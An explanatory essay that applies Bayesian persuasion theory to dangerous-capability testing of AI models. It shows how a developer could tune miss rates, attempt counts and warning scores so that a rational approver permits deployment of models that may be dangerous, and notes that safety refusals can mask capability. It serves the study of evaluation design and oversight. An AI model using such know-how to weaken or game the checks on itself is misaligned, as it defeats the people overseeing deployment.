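# When AI developers prefer weak or strong tests of dangerous capabilities

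## Capability tests and the choice of how much they reveal

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. AI developers run many of these tests on their own models, usually before release, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. A high score is bad news, so a developer that designs its own test also decides how much bad news the test could reveal. Economists study such decisions in information design, the theory of how someone who controls what others will learn chooses what to reveal.

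*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing dangerous capabilities. Evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for instance by withholding release until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, evaluators infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability. The reliability of that inference depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's full ability.

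AI companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house and also engaged outside evaluators, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders often work with limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The US government has its own testing body, CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. CAISSI officials now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

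The approver is whoever decides on deployment after seeing the test result. This can be a regulator, but it is often part of the developer's own company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can also request further evaluation, so an approver does not have to rely on the first test it receives.

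### A biology test and the choices inside it

Anthropic's safety framework defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists whose scarce expertise is now the main barrier to novel weapons.

In one test for signs of CB-2, which Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 with the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It has to predict the numbers for further sequences, then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so the answers should not have been in the model's training data. Someone had to choose nearly every other feature of the test, and most of these choices affect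 how easily a dangerous model could go undetected.

A high score on an easy test reveals little because harmless models also do well, and a low score on a hard test reveals little because even a dangerous model can fail. When a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the warning range on Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Anthropic's test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening is harder. To reach even "low concern", a model must meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 did so for one.

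A test's result depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted. An attacker who can recognise a good result cares about the best attempt, but Anthropic's two warning marks for the RNA task apply to the model's average. Anthropic sampled eight attempts and set the marks at the 75th percentile of the human participants and the top human score. The average passed the lower mark on both prediction and design. One attempt also beat the top human on prediction, so a rule that counted the best attempt would have set off the higher warning as well.

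The tools and time a model is given can also greatly affect its results. In this test, the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while the human participants had two to three hours. According to an outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the humans' resources were worth roughly two to ten times the model's, and the test may understate the model's ability. In a second version of the task, with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, though the gain may come from the reports as well as the larger budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity example in which new software around an unchanged model raised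 its success rate from 5% to 71%.

Further training can raise a score too. A model with safety training may refuse a dangerous task it could perform, and the refusal looks like inability. Anthropic therefore relied largely on a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed for its expert sessions and CB-1 tests. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material close to the task. One developer's framework lists prompting, fine-tuning and tool use as elicitation methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it half marks on this point because the framework never connects the list to the effort a real attacker would make.

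Finally, developers choose the human comparison group and the score that counts as a warning. The 57 people in the RNA comparison came from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, so a model has to be very good to beat three quarters of them. On a virology quiz with images, by contrast, the warning score was the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two long virology tasks, the warning score was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. A warning score of 0.85 would have removed one of those two warnings.

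Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It calls the RNA test "necessary but insufficient", and it gave great weight to sessions in which experts found the model's original ideas weak and its strategic judgment poor. The outside critique agrees with the conclusion, but objects that it may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the company's finding that the successor model also stays below CB-2, but reasonably asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without such a number, an outsider cannot estimate how often the whole procedure would miss a dangerous model.

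### Two kinds of threshold

CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's equivalents are called High and Critical. Reaching a threshold does not by itself rule out release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to release it with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of one of these safeguards, the new monitoring, at about 20%.

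The deployment threshold, t, is the highest probability of the dangerous capability at which the approver still permits deployment. An approver with t = 0.1 will permit deployment if the chance that the model has the capability is 10% or less, and will hold the model back otherwise. One way to set t is to compare how bad it would be to deploy a dangerous model with how bad it would be to hold back a harmless one. If the first mistake is nine times as bad, the expected losses from deploying and from holding back are equal at a probability of 10%.

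Neither company includes a probability in its definitions of capability thresholds, so any value of t for a real developer must be inferred from its conduct. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, but it applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway, which suggests that it does not wait for certainty. Barnett and Thiergart come close to stating a deployment threshold when they propose that regulation halt development if evaluations reveal a "sufficiently high probability of being dangerous", but they do not say how high.

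Treating deployment as a yes-or-no decision also simplifies what companies do. In November 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. In cases like this, the simplification fits best if "deployment" means release without the additional restrictions.

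### How a result changes a belief

The approver starts with a prior, μ0, the probability before the test that the model has the dangerous capability. The test then either clears the model or flags it, and the approver revises the probability by Bayes's rule. The revised probability is the posterior, μ. How far it moves depends on two error rates. The miss rate, m, is the probability that the test clears a model that has the capability. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags a model that lacks it. After a clearance,

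μ = μ0 · m / [μ0 · m + (1 − μ0) · (1 − f)].

Suppose the prior is 0.4, the miss rate is 1/6 and there are no false alarms. These numbers are illustrative, as no developer has published such figures for a real test. Out of 300 models that look alike to the approver before testing, 120 have the capability and 180 do not. The test flags 100 of the dangerous models, misses the other 20 and clears all 180 harmless ones. The posterior after a clearance is therefore 20/200, or 0.1, which is just low enough for an approver with t = 0.1 to permit deployment. The posterior after a flag is 1, because the test flags only dangerous models.

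With a miss rate of 1/2, the same clearance would leave the posterior at 0.25. The approver therefore has to know the miss rate to interpret the result. An approver who believes it is 1/6 when it is really 1/2 will put the probability of danger at 0.1, but a quarter of the models they let through will be dangerous. An openly weak test does not mislead a careful approver in this way, because the approver gives its clearances less weight.

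*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes one possible source of a miss rate. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and gives the tests a sensitivity r at each point on it. If r is constant and the model's true ability is a distance d above the threshold, the tests fail to detect the crossing with probability e^(−rd). This probability is roughly 1/6 when rd is about 1.8. Even sensitive tests can therefore easily miss a model just above the threshold, though mediocre ones would probably catch a model far above it.

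Their model has no false alarms, because a system always fails any test above its true level. One argument supports this assumption. A system that completes a task has shown that it can, which is why Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. But the task is only a proxy for the dangerous capability. Anthropic concedes that the automatic grading of its DNA test may pass designs that would not yield a working virus, and a flag based on such designs could be a false alarm.

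### When one test is more informative than another

A test's informativeness is how much it can move beliefs. Under the standard definition, one test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other. For example, the test with a miss rate of 1/6 and no false alarms (Test A) catches five in six dangerous models. If a random device turned 40% of its flags into clearances, it would catch only half. Nobody could learn more from the scrambled results than from the originals. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a test is more informative than another in this sense exactly when every decision-maker who maximises expected payoff does at least as well with it, whatever the decision.

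Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of tests unranked. Suppose Test B catches every dangerous model but also flags a third of the harmless ones. The table gives the posteriors for both tests, and for a noisier version of each, at a prior of 0.4.

| Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Posterior after clearance | Posterior after flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1/6 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Test A, with 40% of flags turned into clearances | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
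| Test B | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Test B, with 85% of clearances turned into flags | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.43 |

Adding noise to the results of one test cannot turn it into the other. B never clears a dangerous model, so turning A into B would require changing every clearance from A to a flag, which would flag all the harmless models too. A never flags a harmless model, so turning B into A would require changing every flag from B to a clearance, which would clear all the dangerous models.

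Which test is more useful depends on the approver. An approver with t = 0.05 refuses deployment at the prior of 0.4 and still refuses after a clearance from A, so A is useless to that approver, but a clearance from B leads it to permit deployment. An approver with t = 0.7 would permit deployment without any test. It would still do so after a flag from B, which raises the posterior only to 0.67, but would refuse after a flag from A.

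A weak test is different from a lenient one. Test A is lenient, because all its errors favour release, but it is fairly strong. The last test in the table is severe but weak. It flags nearly everything, so a flag moves the posterior only from 0.40 to 0.43. Raising a test's warning score usually makes it more lenient, with more misses and fewer false alarms, and Blackwell's order often does not rank the two versions. Reducing elicitation can have the same effect. But if a test has no false alarms to begin with, less elicitation only adds misses, which makes the test weaker in Blackwell's sense.

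A developer can adjust a test's miss rate and false-alarm rate through its settings. If the developer discloses both rates and the approver applies Bayes's rule correctly to the result, which test does the developer choose?

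## The theorem: how choosing a test can persuade a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who wants a receiver to take some action and can influence her only by choosing the test she will learn from. The receiver sees the test's design and result, updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, and does what is best for herself. In the basic model, tests cost nothing and the sender starts out knowing no more than the receiver.

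### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one and 0 otherwise, so she is willing to convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both have a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

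If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But the best investigation for him leads to convictions 60% of the time. It incriminates all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people are incriminated, and 40 innocent people are cleared. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

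The figure of 3/7 comes from Bayes's rule. If the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent ones, the posterior after an incriminating result is

μ = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 as long as x is at most 3/7. Each additional innocent defendant who looks guilty adds a conviction, so the prosecutor sets x to 3/7.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This is rational, because in each of those cases convicting is no worse for her than acquitting. But the investigation does not help her, because it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals in every 100 defendants with 30 wrongful convictions.

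### Posteriors must average to the prior

The prosecutor's best investigation leads to a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the prior. Every test has this property, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. A rational judge cannot expect the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, because then she should already be more suspicious. In the earlier AI example, Test A leads to posteriors of 0.1 and 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which average to the prior of 0.4.

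Bayes plausibility is also the only constraint. For any list of posteriors, with probabilities that make them average to the prior, some test produces exactly that list. To produce a posterior μ with probability τ, the test should give the corresponding result

- with probability μτ/μ0 when the defendant is guilty, and
- with probability (1 − μ)τ/(1 − μ0) when the defendant is innocent.

For a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6, these formulas give 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 for the guilty and 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 for the innocent, the same probabilities as in the prosecutor's investigation. Because the posteriors must average to the prior, the probabilities of the different results add up to 1 for both the guilty and the innocent.

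The prosecutor can therefore set aside the details of subpoenas and forensic tests and choose how to spread the judge's posteriors around 0.3. He also needs no more than two results. If several results lead to conviction, he can merge them into one. The merged posterior is an average of numbers that are all at least 0.5, so the judge still convicts.

### The payoff curve and its concave closure

We can graph the problem with the judge's posterior on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the prosecutor's expected payoff at that posterior on the vertical axis. This payoff curve is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 for posteriors of 0.5 or more.

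A test with two results gives two points on the curve. The prosecutor's expected payoff from the test is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between those points, because the same probabilities that average the posteriors to 0.3 also average the payoffs. Full disclosure gives the line between the two ends of the curve, (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose height at the prior is 0.3. The best investigation gives the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), whose height there is 0.6.

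The concave closure is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff curve. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here it rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the prosecutor can get from any test.

He cannot do better because the payoff curve never goes above the line of height 2μ that extends the rising part of the closure. The expected payoff from a test is an average of heights on the curve, so it cannot exceed the average of the line's heights at the same posteriors. The posteriors average to 0.3 for every test, so the line's average height is always 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, generalise this argument and interpret such a line as a price for beliefs. Here, each percentage point of belief in guilt is worth two percentage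 points in the probability of conviction.

The closure also gives the answer for other priors. At a prior of 0.1, the best investigation leads to conviction 20% of the time, and at 0.45, 90% of the time. From 0.5 upwards, the judge convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from investigating.

With more than two actions, the curve has more steps, and the best test may leave the receiver uncertain whatever the result. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm invests nothing if it thinks the probability of a good economy is below 1/4. It makes a small investment, worth 1 to her, if the probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and a large one, worth 2, if it is 3/4 or higher. If the firm starts at 1/2, her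 best report moves it to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. This gives her 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from no report or from full disclosure.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the mathematics behind this theorem in the 1960s, partly with Richard Stearns, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Sorin's review of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, the 1995 book that collects the reports, they studied two opponents who play the same game repeatedly when only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player's moves gradually reveal what he knows. Aumann and Maschler's "splitting lemma" shows that he can steer the other player's beliefs to any posteriors that average to the prior, and the long-run value of the game is the height of a concave closure. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that their methods are very similar to these.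 They added the setting of a sender who designs a test, and general results about which tests such a sender chooses.

### When no information or full information is best

If the payoff curve is concave, the sender does best with an uninformative test. A straight line between two points on a concave curve never rises above the curve, so spreading out the posteriors cannot raise the sender's expected payoff. If the curve is convex, the sender does best with a fully revealing test, because these lines lie on or above the curve and the highest one joins its two ends.

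Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. She sets policy at the level she expects to be best for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average, with weight α on what is best for society and 1 − α on some fixed extreme position. His expected payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the policy level she expects to be best, plus terms whose average no study can change. If α is above 1/2, this payoff is convex and he funds a fully revealing study. If α is below 1/2, it is concave and he funds none. His choice doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed position is.

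That prediction fits badly with the common observation that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs have a different shape from those in the model. The same three explanations could apply whenever a real sender departs from the theory.

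Many payoff curves, including the prosecutor's, are neither concave nor convex. For these, Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether there is any information the sender would share. Such information exists if there is some belief that the sender, if he privately held it, would want the receiver to act on instead of the prior. If there is no such belief, no test can help him, because every possible result leads to an action he likes no better than the one he would get anyway. A prosecutor who faces a prior of 0.6 is in this position.

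If there is such information, some test helps as long as the receiver is not indifferent between actions at the prior. Suppose a small investigation moves the judge's belief from 0.3 either up to 0.5 or slightly down to 0.29. The higher posterior occurs about 5% of the time and leads the judge to convict. The lower one doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit anyway. This argument applies only if the receiver does not react to small changes in belief. That is almost always true of a judge with two options, but not of a politician who adjusts her policy a little with each new piece of evidence.

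### What the best test looks like

Under the best investigation, the judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts. Both features hold in many settings beyond this example.

Both follow from trying to improve a worse investigation. Suppose an investigation incriminates 24 guilty and 24 innocent defendants out of 100 and clears the other 52, of whom 6 are guilty. The judge convicts 48. If the prosecutor changes the investigation to incriminate those 6 guilty defendants as well, he gets 54 convictions, and the posterior probability of guilt for each rises from 0.5 to 0.56. The judge needs only 0.5 to convict, so the prosecutor can also incriminate 6 more innocent people, which brings the posterior back down to 0.5 and the total up to 60. The investigation then clears no guilty defendants, and the posterior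 for those it incriminates is exactly high enough for the judge to convict.

In general, under a test that is best for the sender, the receiver takes the sender's worst action only when she is certain that it is right. The worst action is one that is worse for the sender than every other action, whatever the truth. The indifference result also needs a condition that excludes coincidental ties in the sender's preferences, and it depends on the sender knowing exactly the belief at which the receiver will switch actions. If the judge has private information or can look for more evidence herself, the sharp step in the payoff curve becomes a slope, and the best test may leave her with a clear preference.

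The 60% conviction rate assumes that the judge convicts when she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that this assumption rarely matters. The prosecutor can aim for a posterior of 0.51 instead, which gives the judge a definite reason to convict and still wins him a conviction 58.8% of the time. The paper's exception is a judge who considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally good sentences, facing a prosecutor who prefers acquittal to execution. Stronger evidence of guilt does not help him in that case, because it never gives her a reason to prefer one sentence over the other.

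A judge who is easier to persuade may learn less. If she were willing to convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt, the prosecutor would choose a less informative investigation that incriminates 45 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and 75% of defendants would be convicted. In the lobbyist example, a higher α can have the opposite effect, leading the lobbyist to commission a fully revealing study instead of none. Bringing the two sides' interests closer together can therefore increase or reduce the information the sender provides.

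### The commitment assumption

All of this assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that the prosecutor reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that without this commitment, the prosecutor can only make unsupported claims, so the judge ignores him and acquits everyone. They also consider a prosecutor who can commit but cannot use a randomized investigation, so that all innocent defendants must get the same result. His best option is to reveal everything, which leads to a 30% conviction rate.

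Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the assumption is strong, but argue that it is weaker than it looks. It does not require a perfect test, because the "truth" can be defined as the result of the most informative test available, and the sender then chooses how much noise to add to it. The sender also doesn't have to promise to stop testing. If more testing were worthwhile after some result, he could have built it into the original test, so he has nothing to gain from further testing after the best test.

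The outcome is the same even if he can withhold results, provided that the receiver knows which test he ran and that he cannot forge the results he shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010) prove this in the web appendix to the article. He could create the same pattern of beliefs by choosing a different test and reporting it in full.

They also name settings where the assumption is roughly true. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they willingly disclose the rest. Leading medical journals accept a randomised trial only if its design was publicly registered before the first patient enrolled.

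The medical example is less reassuring than it sounds. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a finding that, of 4,209 trials whose results legally had to be reported within one year, only about 41% met the deadline. Companies can also run further trials after approval and withhold bad results. In the paper's model, the sender runs one public test, then runs private tests that the receiver cannot observe and chooses which of their results to disclose.

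Whether this hurts the sender depends on what the receiver believes after the public test. Suppose she can take one of three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to him, and she takes the one worth 2 when she thinks the probability that the truth is good for him is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the public test leaves her belief in that range, he can privately find out the truth and tell her only if it is good. She knows this, so his silence makes her suspicious. If she is unsure enough about how many private tests he can run, he can no longer get the full payoff. The prosecutor's best investigation does not have this weakness, because it leaves the judge either certain of innocence or already willing to convict.

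Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, go further by making all testing private, while still ruling out forged results. In their example, a buyer will adopt a product if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, and the prior is 1/2. With full commitment, the seller's best test passes every good product and 1/3 of the bad ones. Suppose instead that the seller can secretly repeat the test, with an even chance after each attempt of being able to run another, and shows only the best result. In equilibrium he can still get the full-commitment payoff, but only with a stricter test that passes 1/5 of bad products on each attempt. Repeated attempts raise the overall share to 1/3, and the buyer takes that into account. This is the seller's best equilibrium, and it allows the buyer to respond very sceptically to unexpected disclosures. Dai and colleagues restrict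 such responses more tightly, which partly explains why their results are less favourable to senders.

Tampering can also lead to a stricter official test. In the model behind the central bank example, Lipnowski and colleagues suppose that the sender can sometimes secretly replace the report with one of her choosing. If the prosecutor can override the official result 20% of the time, he always substitutes an incriminating one. The judge will then convict only if the official investigation incriminates at most 2/7 of the innocent, instead of 3/7, and the prosecutor still wins convictions in 60% of cases. If he can override more than 3/7 of results, even a perfect official investigation cannot persuade the judge, and convictions fall from 60% to zero. In the central bank case, the firm benefits from some tampering. When the bank resists pressure only two thirds of the time, the leader has to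 commission a fully revealing report, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

None of these variations gives the sender more than he gets with full commitment, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in their appendix that this holds in general. Any other way of communicating, such as unsupported claims, costly signals or lies that carry a penalty, leads the receiver in equilibrium to take certain actions with certain probabilities. The sender could get the same actions from an honest test whose results recommend them, and the receiver would follow the recommendations for the same reasons as before. The height of the concave closure is therefore an upper bound on what any sender can achieve, whether or not he can commit.

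The bound applies only to a receiver who shares the sender's prior and interprets the evidence correctly. A judge who believed the investigation incriminated 3/7 of the innocent, when it really incriminated all of them, would convict every defendant.

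## What the theory predicts for a developer facing a deployment threshold

Suppose a developer earns 1 if the approver permits deployment and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the model has the dangerous capability. As in the basic persuasion model, the developer discloses the test's design, reports the result truthfully, pays nothing for testing and shares the approver's prior. This reverses the prosecutor's problem, because the developer needs the approver to think the capability is unlikely after seeing the result.

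Kamenica and Gentzkow proved their theorem for senders and receivers in general. No published paper appears to solve the specific case of an AI developer facing a deployment threshold, so the results here are derived from the theorem, and their numbers are illustrative. The deployment threshold t is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

### A model that already looks safe

The developer's payoff is 1 if the posterior probability of the dangerous capability is at most 0.1, and 0 if it is higher. At a prior of 0.05, the approver permits deployment without any test. A fully revealing test could only hurt the developer, because it would find the capability 5% of the time and so lower the chance of deployment from 1 to 0.95.

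The developer does not have to avoid testing altogether, though. A test does it no harm if even a flag leaves the posterior at 0.1 or below. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 43% of harmless ones. After a flag, the posterior is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.43) ≈ 0.099,

and the approver still permits deployment. The developer could truthfully advertise a test that catches nine dangerous models in ten, run it, get a flag and release the model with the consent of a fully rational approver.

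The theory predicts that developers whose models look safe will avoid tests that could change the deployment decision, though they may still run many others. Someone counting published evaluations can't tell the two kinds apart. To do that, they would have to ask which result, if any, would have stopped the release.

### A model that looks dangerous

If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 0.4, then without a test the approver refuses deployment. A fully revealing test clears the 60% of models that are harmless, so the developer's chance of deployment rises from 0 to 0.6.

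The best test does slightly better. Its form follows from two observations. Flagging a harmless model costs the developer a deployment and makes the remaining clearances less convincing, so the best test has no false alarms. Missing a dangerous model gains a deployment, so the developer raises the miss rate m for as long as the approver still accepts a clearance. The limit comes where the posterior after a clearance equals t:

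μ0 · m / (μ0 · m + 1 − μ0) = t.

Solving for m gives

m = t(1 − μ0) / [μ0(1 − t)].

At a prior of 0.4, this is 0.06/0.36 = 1/6. The best test is therefore Test A from the earlier comparison, which clears 200 of every 300 such models, so the chance of deployment is 0.667.

The concave closure confirms that no other test does better. It is flat at 1 up to the threshold and then falls in a straight line from (0.1, 1) to (1, 0). The line's endpoints lie at Test A's two posteriors, 0.1 and 1. The closure's height at the prior is (1 − μ0)/(1 − t) = 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.667.

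A developer could come close to this test by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, independently each time, and a harmless model never does. If one success is enough to flag a model, the miss rate after n attempts is 0.8^n. Eight attempts give a miss rate of 0.168, just too high for the approver to accept a clearance, and nine give 0.134. The developer would choose nine, for a deployment chance of 0.654. It would have no reason to run a tenth, which could only flag dangerous models that the first nine missed.

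No one has to randomize the test results deliberately, because the model's performance already varies by chance between attempts. This makes the prediction less fragile than it would be if it relied on a developer to randomize them.

### Tests get stronger as suspicion rises

The best miss rate is the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. A threshold probability of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, and a prior probability of 0.4 has odds of 2/3, so the best miss rate is (1/9)/(2/3) = 1/6. If the prior odds double, the best miss rate halves.

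| Prior | Miss rate of the best test | Chance of deployment with no test | With full revelation | With the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No informative test needed | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Above the threshold, the developer wants a stronger test as the prior rises, so the slogan "weak tests below the threshold, strong tests above it" is only roughly right. At a prior of 0.11, just above the threshold, the developer wants a very weak test that misses 90% of dangerous models, because the approver needs only a little reassurance and a clearance from a poor test provides it. At a prior of 0.8, the developer wants a test that misses fewer than 3%. None of these tests has false alarms, so Blackwell's order ranks them all,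 with the tests for higher priors being more informative.

A stricter approver has the same effect as a higher prior. At a prior of 0.4, the best miss rate is 0.375 for a threshold t of 0.2, about 0.08 for t = 0.05 and about 0.015 for t = 0.01. A lower threshold can also lead a developer that would otherwise want no informative test to want a fairly strong one. At a prior of 0.05, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the best choice from no test to a test with a miss rate of 0.19.

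The values in the last two columns of the table are close. For any prior above the threshold, the best test makes deployment 1/(1 − t) times as likely as full revelation does. That is about 11% more likely when t = 0.1 and about 1% more likely when t = 0.01. A developer facing a strict approver therefore gains a great deal by running some convincing test, but very little more by fine-tuning the test's weaknesses. Even a small benefit from a reputation for thorough testing could outweigh the gain from fine-tuning.

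For models that look dangerous, the harder problem may be that no available test is strong enough. If the best available test has no false alarms and a miss rate of 1/4, it can secure deployment only at priors up to about 0.31. A miss rate of 1/10 raises that limit to about 0.53. In the detection model of Bova, Di Stefano and Han, where the miss rate is e^(−rd), the required rd doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 as the prior rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so tests would have to be twice as sensitive for a model the same distance above the threshold. A developer whose models look dangerous therefore has a selfish reason to pay for better evaluation methods.

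### The approver gains nothing from the best test

The developer's best test leaves the approver no better off than having no test. A threshold of 0.1 means that deploying a dangerous model is 9 times as bad for the approver as holding back a harmless one, so these mistakes can be counted as losses of 9 and 1. In the earlier example of 300 models with a prior of 0.4, an approver without a test holds back every model, including 180 harmless ones, for a loss of 180. With the developer's best test, the approver holds back no harmless models but deploys 20 dangerous ones, for a loss of 20 × 9 = 180. The test replaces one kind of mistake with another, as the prosecutor's investigation did.

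A modest improvement in the test, from a miss rate of 1/6 to 1/12, would halve the approver's loss to 90, because the approver would deploy 10 dangerous models instead of 20. The developer would get 190 deployments instead of 200. A fully revealing test would eliminate the approver's loss and reduce the developer's deployments from 200 to 180.

The approver and the developer disagree most about testing near the threshold. Information is worth most to the approver there, because it is nearly indifferent between deploying and refusing. For 300 models, a perfect test would save the approver 135 at a prior of 0.05, 270 at 0.1, 180 at 0.4 and 60 at 0.8. But near the threshold a developer wants no informative test, or only a very weak one.

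The developer's best test also leaves the approver at the belief where a second test would be most valuable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can request further evaluation, and such a power can affect which test the developer chooses even if the group never uses it. Suppose the approver could run a perfect follow-up test that adds a loss of 0.45 per model on the same scale. If a clearance left the posterior at 0.1, deployment would carry an expected loss of 0.9, so the approver would run the follow-up. The developer can avoid this by choosing a test that lowers the posterior after a clearance to 0.05, where deployment carries an expected loss of exactly 0.45. The miss rate of its best test then falls from 1/6 to about 0.08, and the number of dangerous models deployed falls from 20 to about 9.

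A published rule allowing deployment only at a posterior of 0.05 or less would have the same effect if the approver could stick to it. But an approver who considers 0.1 acceptable would be tempted to waive the rule for a model with a posterior of 0.07.

### Tests with equal accuracy in both directions

A developer can build the best test only if it can set the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. But some features of a test, such as careless grading, may cause both kinds of error. Suppose a test has a single accuracy *a*, between 0.5 and 1, meaning that the test catches a share *a* of dangerous models and clears the same share of harmless ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a close precedent by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo (2007), who studied a sender controlling a sequence of symmetric two-result signals.

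With this restriction, the developer's choice no longer changes smoothly with the prior. At a prior of 0.4, a clearance is convincing enough to allow deployment only if the test's accuracy is at least 6/7, or about 0.857. The chance of deployment is 0.571 at that accuracy and rises to 0.6 as accuracy rises to 1, so the developer wants a perfect test. A more accurate test clears more harmless models and fewer dangerous ones, and the first effect is larger because harmless models are more common at this prior.

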